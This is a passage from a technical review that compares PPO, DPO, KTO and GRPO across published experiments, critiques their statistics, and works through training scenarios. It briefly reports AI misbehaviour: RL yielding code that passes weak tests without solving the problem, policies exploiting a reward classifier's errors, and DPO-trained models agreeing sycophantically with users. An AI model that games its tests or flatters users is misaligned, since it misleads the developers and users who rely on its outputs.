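Li also trained 1.5-billion-parameter models with both methods, using five random seeds for each. KTO averaged 50.5% and DPO 49.8%. The difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show the methods are equal. Scores varied by more than 2 points between runs of the same method, so the 95% interval for KTO's lead runs from about −2.5 to +3.9 points. With that much variation, five runs per method can reliably detect only a gap of about 4 points or more.

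The evidence at 7 billion parameters is even weaker. A software error made repeated runs identical, so the DPO repeats don't show how much scores vary by chance, and KTO has only one score. If runs at this size vary as much as those at 1.5 billion, a gap of 3.6 points could easily be due to chance.

The differences also disappeared outside the training task. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored 26.6% with KTO and 26.5% with DPO. On three tests of general reasoning, the KTO model averaged 59.4%, the DPO model 59.2%, and the untrained model 59.3%.

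Li tested no PPO model but tested three variants of GRPO. At 1.5 billion parameters, the best variant reached 58.0% on GSM8K, 8.9 points above DPO. Li attributes this lead to learning online, and estimates that changing the loss function shifts scores by only about one point. But the other two variants reached 39.6% and 5.2%, so an online method can do far worse than DPO if its loss is badly chosen. On MATH, the best variant led DPO by only 0.1 points.

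### Instruction following and specialised tasks

The tests above have answers that a program can check. For general instructions, Liu and colleagues compared the methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with stored and with fresh responses. They labelled both sets with the same reward model and kept the amount of data roughly equal. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained models' answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo.

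| Method | Stored responses | Fresh responses |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.1 | 25.0 |
| KTO | 17.4 | 22.5 |
| GRPO | 15.5 | 25.1 |

*AlpacaEval 2 win rate in per cent, adjusted for length.*

DPO led KTO by 0.7 points with stored responses, and by 0.5 points when another model had written those responses. The standard error of a single score in similar runs was about 1.3 points, so these leads are too small to mean much. DPO's 2.5-point lead with fresh responses may be real, but it is small compared with the 5 to 7 points that each method gained from using fresh responses.

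KTO doesn't need pairs, but here too it trained on pairs split into separate responses. For the fresh responses, the researchers formed each pair from the best and worst of eight. They report that this worked better than labelling each response by a fixed cut-off on its score.

Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane found equally close results on IFEval, where neither method improved on SFT by more than 2 points. Jung and colleagues, however, found that KTO did worse on one of their two datasets.

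Some kinds of data put one method at a disadvantage for a clear reason, as the nearly identical pairs in *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* did with DPO. *Chain of Strategy Optimization Makes Large Language Models Better Emotional Supporter* (2025) compared DPO with KTO and three other losses on emotional support conversations. All five worked, and some beat DPO. The researchers tuned beta and the other method-specific settings but used DPO's remaining training settings for all of them, which may have held back methods that need a different learning rate.

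### All three methods on unfamiliar material

*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (January 2026) tested how well PPO, DPO and KTO each cope when the test material differs from the training material. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B with small adapters. In one experiment, they trained the models to summarise Reddit posts, then tested them on both Reddit posts and news articles. GPT-5-nano compared each summary with a human-written one.

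| Training of Llama-3.1-8B, all on Reddit data | Reddit posts | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| SFT | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 |
| SFT, then KTO | 81.1 | 51.1 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 |

*Win rate against human-written summaries, in per cent.*

The DPO model scored far higher than the PPO and GRPO models on Reddit posts and at most 1.6 points lower on news. The researchers conclude that DPO and KTO specialise too much in their training domain, because their scores fall by 30 points or more on news. But DPO's drop is large mainly because its score on Reddit posts was so high.

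Strangely, PPO training on Reddit posts lowered the SFT model's win rate on that same material by 15 points, to just below that of the untrained model. The researchers attribute this partly to PPO's instability.

The PPO runs are poor evidence about PPO in general, because other results also suggest that they went wrong. In a safety experiment with OLMo, two of the PPO models gave safe answers 36.6% and 36.8% of the time, against 35.9% for the untrained model, even though every PPO run began from an SFT model. The settings were also unusual: each reward lost 1% of its value per token, so a score at the end of a 100-token summary counted for only 37% of its value at the first token.

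The comparison between DPO and KTO has a different problem, which is the choice of learning rates. The study lists one for each method, 1 × 10⁻⁵ for DPO and 8 × 10⁻⁷ for KTO. KTO's inventors recommend a rate 2 to 10 times higher than DPO's, but here it was about 12 times lower. KTO may therefore have done worse than DPO on summaries because training changed the model less.

A method that changes the policy less will preserve more of what SFT taught it, good or bad, which would also explain two results in KTO's favour. When the researchers sampled 16 summaries of the same article, KTO's varied in meaning almost as much as the SFT model's (0.41 against 0.46 on their scale), while DPO's varied much less (0.24). When they first trained OLMo on safe responses written by a larger model, 99.8% of its answers were safe. DPO then lowered this to 74.5%, while KTO kept it above 95%.

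The researchers recommend KTO for safety when no such synthetic data are available. The main evidence for this is a test on OLMo without SFT, in which 76.5% of KTO's answers to prompts about violence were safe, compared with 58.1% of DPO's. But after SFT on a mixture of violence and cybercrime data, both methods scored about 65% on the violence prompts, and DPO led by 82.7% to 70.9% on the cybercrime prompts, which supplied the preference data. On Llama, KTO scored 70.5% on the violence prompts without SFT and 35.5% after SFT on the cybercrime data. That 35-point drop is larger than any of these gaps between KTO and DPO.

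Changing the data had a large effect on summaries too. A 70-billion-parameter model summarised news articles, and its summaries served as the preferred responses for both stages of training. DPO's win rate on news rose from 58.1% to 78.5%, and KTO's from 51.1% to 83.0%. SFT alone reached 83.4%, so preference training on these data added nothing, and DPO made the model worse. A tenth of the synthetic data gave similar win rates of 83.7% with SFT, 84.4% with KTO and 77.1% with DPO.

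### Which differences survive equal tuning?

Using the same settings for every method can favour some over others, because they may work best at different settings. Li used a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁶ throughout, which is twice the usual rate for DPO and a fifth of the rate KTO's inventors recommend. A fairer test would try the same number of settings for each method and compare the best results.

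Monteiro Paes and colleagues came close to this for PPO and DPO when they varied each method's settings. PPO's best run beat DPO's best on safety, but the two were level on summarisation. The safety lead is uncertain because DPO's best safety result came at the lowest learning rate and lowest beta tested, so its best setting may lie outside the tested range.

In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) gave 17 methods, including PPO, DPO and KTO, the same computing budget. For each method, they tried every combination of three values for each of three settings, and consulted the method's inventors about the ranges. They did more than 3,500 training runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, with two rewards, and holding helpful and harmless conversations.

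The best group consisted of DPO, its relative IPO, GRPO, REINFORCE (a simple reinforcement learning method), and a method that imitates the best of several sampled responses. It did not include PPO or KTO. PPO had ranked above DPO in 2024, but this version of DPO collected new preferences during training, so it no longer had the disadvantage of learning only from stored responses.

The ranking is also less precise than the number of runs suggests. It can separate good methods from bad ones, but it can't put the good ones in order. Spangher and colleagues calculated win rates using a 7-billion-parameter model as the judge, and they estimate that it was right about 70% of the time. If its errors are random, a method that truly wins 70% of comparisons appears to win 58%, and one that truly wins 60% appears to win 54%. With 200 prompts, each of these figures has a standard error of about 3.5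 points, so even a real 10-point difference could easily disappear or reverse.

The best-supported finding is that methods that learn from fresh responses produce better models than DPO on stored ones. Xu, Ivison, Lanchantin, Liu and their colleagues found this with different models and judges, although the difference ranged from under a point to more than 20. PPO's loss does not seem to be the cause, since DPO with fresh responses did as well as GRPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments and better than PPO in Spangher and colleagues' ranking.

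KTO's 13.5-point lead over DPO on GSM8K has not reappeared in later tests by other researchers. In those that used several seeds or benchmarks, the two methods mostly scored within about 2 points of each other, and neither was consistently ahead. Whether full PPO beats a well-tuned KTO is still largely untested. Spangher and colleagues placed neither in their best-performing group, and in the domain-shift study, PPO barely worked and KTO was trained with a very low learning rate.

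## When is each method the better choice?

The usual advice is PPO for developers with a reliable reward and plenty of computing power, DPO for those with clean preference pairs, and KTO for those with binary, unbalanced or noisy feedback. Roitman's table roughly matches this advice. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) adds that DPO gains simplicity and stability but gives up exploration, meaning the chance to try new responses and learn from their scores.

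Ethayarajh and colleagues, who invented KTO, call it the natural choice for binary feedback, especially when desirable and undesirable examples are unequal in number. For preference pairs, they think DPO will do better if the data contain few mistakes and contradictions, because KTO may underfit. If the data contain many, they think KTO will do better. They conclude that no single loss is best in every situation.

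Their rule about noise is hard to apply because they give no threshold. They also consider most public preference datasets noisy, including the AI-labelled UltraFeedback, so by their rule KTO should beat DPO on nearly all the data that researchers use. In later tests, however, the two have usually scored about the same.

Lambert thinks the choice of algorithm matters far less than the data and the starting model. In his view, reinforcement learning (RL) does slightly better than DPO, but DPO can be good enough because it lets developers test changes to the data quickly. The published comparisons support his view better than they support choosing a method by the format of the data.

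### A million thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks

Suppose a product team has 900,000 thumbs up and 100,000 thumbs down. KTO fits this format, since few prompts will have the two judged responses that DPO needs. The team would leave the desirable weight at 1 and set the undesirable weight between 6 and 9 to stay within the range recommended in the KTO paper.

This correction can suppress good answers on topics where users approve of fewer responses. With an undesirable weight of 9, KTO makes a response more likely only if over 90% of its labels are desirable. If users approve of 97% of role-play responses and 80% of tax answers, KTO will make the typical role-play response more likely and the typical tax answer less likely. Setting the weights separately for each topic would help. For tax, an undesirable weight of 4 lowers the threshold to 80%, so KTO favours answers that users like more than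 the average tax answer.

Weights can't correct for users who reward flattery on every topic, so before training, the team should have experts rate a few hundred of the responses and compare those ratings with the users' thumbs. If the two agree, the team could start with KTO, or train a reward model on the thumbs and combine it with other rewards in online training. Otherwise, the thumbs are more useful for finding problems than for training.

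The best choice would also change if the product could show some users two responses side by side. Those comparisons would avoid the topic bias, and the team could use them for DPO or for a reward model.

### 60,000 ranked pairs and one server

DPO is the sensible first choice for a laboratory with 60,000 ranked pairs and one server. *Preference Optimization Improves Definition Generation* (2026) describes training models of about 7 billion parameters with DPO and small adapters on one or two graphics cards. Each pass through the data took at most two hours. Training all the weights takes longer, but at the speed Liao and colleagues reported, a server with eight of the same cards could try nine combinations of settings in about 36 hours.

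PPO's four networks would also fit on that server. For a 7-billion-parameter model, they would take up 252 GB of its 640 GB, not counting activations and text generation. Time is the larger obstacle. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, gives training times for long reasoning. One pass through the RL prompts took 14 days on nine machines, and improved software reduced this to 7 days on five. At that rate, a single machine would need about five weeks. Training a model to write short answers would take far less time, since the responses in *Olmo 3* averaged more than 10,000 tokens.

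The laboratory should first check where the responses came from. If other models generated them, SFT on the preferred responses will bring the policy closer to the data. The laboratory should also relabel a few hundred pairs to see how often people disagree. If they disagree often, KTO is worth trying, which takes little work because software can split the same pairs into single responses.

A good reward model would affect the choice of method more than noise would, and a laboratory no longer has to train its own. *Rufus-Air* (2026) used the prompts from HH-RLHF but not the labels. It scored the policy's own responses with an open reward model and trained with GRPO, the relative of PPO without a value model. It used GRPO rather than DPO so that the reward would apply to the policy's current responses. With one server, a less demanding option would be to sample fresh responses once, score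 them and run another round of DPO. But if the 60,000 judgements came from specialists such as doctors, a general reward model may not reflect their standards, and the stored pairs remain the better training data.

*StatLLaMA* (2026) reports the opposite switch, from GRPO to DPO, after GRPO gave disappointing results on a small model for statistics. The developers had only 2,255 statistics examples for GRPO and added school mathematics problems, so the data may explain those results better than the method does.

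### A coding model with program tests

The usual advice works best for a coding model, with GRPO in place of PPO. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how JetBrains finished training Mellum 2 with a variant of GRPO. A program could check the answer to every prompt, so the developers didn't need a reward model, whose errors might have overwhelmed the training signal.

Whether this works depends on how hard the problems are. GRPO learns from a problem only if some attempts pass and others fail:

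| Chance that one attempt passes | Useful problems with 8 attempts | Useful problems with 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% |

*Share of problems with at least one pass and one failure, if attempts are independent.*

Before training its 7-billion-parameter model, Olmo 3 therefore had the model attempt each problem eight times and removed the problems it solved more than five times. During training, Olmo 3 also replaced any group of responses that all earned the same reward. If most problems are too hard, a team can begin with SFT on worked solutions or, as Olmo 3 tried, give partial credit for the share of tests passed.

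Weak tests are a reason to hesitate before using RL, because it will produce programs that pass them without solving the problem. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, checked its largest model's successful runs on a coding benchmark for this kind of cheating. Slow tests are a smaller problem. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA moved software engineering tasks into a separate RL stage so that they wouldn't hold up quicker ones. A team that can run its tests only once could store the passing and failing programs and use DPO or KTO. Tests don't measure readability, so a team that wants readable code also needs human or automated judgements.

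### Making a rare harmful response rarer

Suppose one response in 10,000 contains dangerous instructions, and a safety team wants to reduce this without making the model refuse more harmless requests. A PPO run with 512 responses per batch would produce a harmful one about once in 20 batches. Harmful examples would be just as rare in DPO or KTO data collected from ordinary use. So the team first needs to find prompts that often produce harmful responses. If 5% of the responses to those prompts are harmful, a batch of 512 would contain about 26 examples.

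If the team uses KTO with 1,000 harmful responses and 20,000 good ones, following Ethayarajh and colleagues' suggestion for toxic output would mean setting the undesirable weight above 20. This could hurt performance, since their own test of such a weighting sharply lowered the BBH score. KTO's fading updates are not a problem here, because making a response 100 times less likely requires a log-ratio of only −4.6. At that point, with beta at 0.1 and a reference point of zero, KTO still applies 95% of its maximum update weight.

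Controlling what replaces the harmful response is harder. If the data contain only responses to avoid, the model may learn to refuse any similar request. The team therefore also needs harmless prompts that resemble the dangerous ones, such as a question about storing bleach safely alongside one about making a toxic gas. For DPO, the preference data should rank a safe answer above the harmful one on dangerous prompts, and a helpful answer above a refusal on harmless ones. Pairs of two refusals are best left out, because training on them made models refuse fewer unsafe requests in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

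With a few thousand preference pairs and no automatic judge, DPO with an added SFT term is a reasonable choice. If there are reliable classifiers for both harm and unnecessary refusal, the case for online RL is stronger, because it can penalise both faults in the policy's latest responses. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a single RL stage that covers safety, chat, instruction following, coding and mathematics.

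The team will need a classifier for testing in any case. To be 95% confident that the harmful rate is below one in 100,000, the team would have to examine about 300,000 responses to ordinary prompts and find no harmful ones. It should not test with the classifier that supplied the training reward, because the policy may have learned to exploit that classifier's mistakes.

### What developers do now

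Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 describe several different orders of training:

- **SFT, DPO, RL.** *Technical Report of TeleChat2, TeleChat2.5 and T1* (2025) describes this order for its two newer models, with RL reserved for mathematics and coding. Olmo 3's reasoning models follow the same order.
- **RL, then DPO.** In *Ministral 3* (2026), the reasoning models get online DPO after RL, to improve conversation. A reward model scores fresh responses after the software removes the reasoning text.
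- **SFT, then RL.** Mellum 2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models follow this order, as does the model in *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Nemotron 3 Super's training put RL from human feedback last. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA combined it with RL on checkable tasks, sending each response to a program or a reward model as appropriate.
- **RL, then SFT.** K2-Horizon's developers did this for three of their six models, including the largest.

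*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, gives the standard order as SFT, preference tuning and then RL. *WildTrace* (2026) calls SFT, DPO and RL the three key parts of a modern training recipe. Most of the 2026 model reports above go from SFT to RL without a DPO stage. This sample is small and weighted towards reasoning and agent models, so DPO may be more common elsewhere.

PPO is now used mainly in the form of GRPO, which keeps its clipped objective. Developers have used GRPO or a variant to train Olmo 3, Mellum 2, Nemotron 3 Ultra, Rufus-Air and the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Lambert expected reasoning models to bring developers back to RL for human preferences too, and the Nemotron and Rufus-Air recipes fit that prediction.

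KTO is much rarer in these recipes. *Bittensor Agent Arenas as a Trajectory Primitive* (2026) describes a shopping agent whose training included a KTO stage. The agent solved 32 of 75 test problems both before and after KTO, and a version with a different beta did worse on every type of problem, so the developers kept the earlier model. With only 75 problems, the test could easily have missed a gain of several points.

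Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish complete training recipes for their leading closed models, so outsiders can't tell how widely these companies still use PPO. In its 2025 account of the GPT-4o sycophancy problem, for example, OpenAI mentions SFT and RL with several rewards but doesn't name the RL algorithm.

### Using more than one method

A developer who uses DPO and then RL doesn't have to choose between them. Olmo 3's developers tested what each stage contributes, using a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model and 1,000 steps of RL:

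| Training | Average of 10 benchmarks | AIME 2025 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (coding) | IFEval (instructions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT, DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT, RL | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT, DPO, RL | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO alone added 2.6 points to the average, RL alone added 1.8, and the two together added 4.0, so their gains were mostly additive. DPO gave the best coding score but slightly weakened instruction following, which RL then improved by more than 6 points. Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

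Running RL after DPO gave a better final model on average than running it directly after SFT, because DPO gave RL a higher starting point. RL itself added less after DPO (1.4 points) than after SFT (1.8), although the report says that it brings greater improvements after DPO. DPO also raised the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts, which gives RL more successes to reinforce.

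Nobody judged the DPO pairs used to train the reasoning model. A 32-billion-parameter model wrote every preferred response and a 0.6-billion-parameter model wrote every rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model's answer would usually be better. Further SFT on the preferred responses alone lowered the average on the same benchmarks from 70.3 to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. The contrast between the two responses was therefore useful even though imitating the better one lowered the scores. Developers can generate such pairs cheaply, so they can use DPO without human comparisons.

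When stages are combined, a fault can also carry over from one to the next. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO, and that the problem persisted through RL. DPO on pairs judged by GPT-4.1 produced less sycophancy than DPO on pairs that matched a stronger model's response with a weaker model's. RL on checkable tasks is unlikely to remove a fault that its tests don't measure, so developers need to test the model after every stage.

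The three-way table has no place for the order of stages, and it also leaves out newer kinds of training. DeepSeek-V4's developers trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, using SFT and GRPO, and then combined more than ten of them by *on-policy distillation*. In this method the new model writes its own responses and learns to match the specialists' token probabilities, by minimising

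$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where π_Ei is specialist i and w_i is its weight. Here the KL divergence pulls the policy towards better models instead of holding it near its starting point, and the specialists provide feedback on every token.

DeepSeek also stopped using conventional reward models for tasks that programs can't check. The policy scores responses against written criteria, and RL trains it both to generate responses and to score them, with only a small amount of human labelling. This recipe has no DPO or KTO stage, no value model and no separate reward model, so most rows of the usual table comparing PPO, DPO and KTO don't apply to it.
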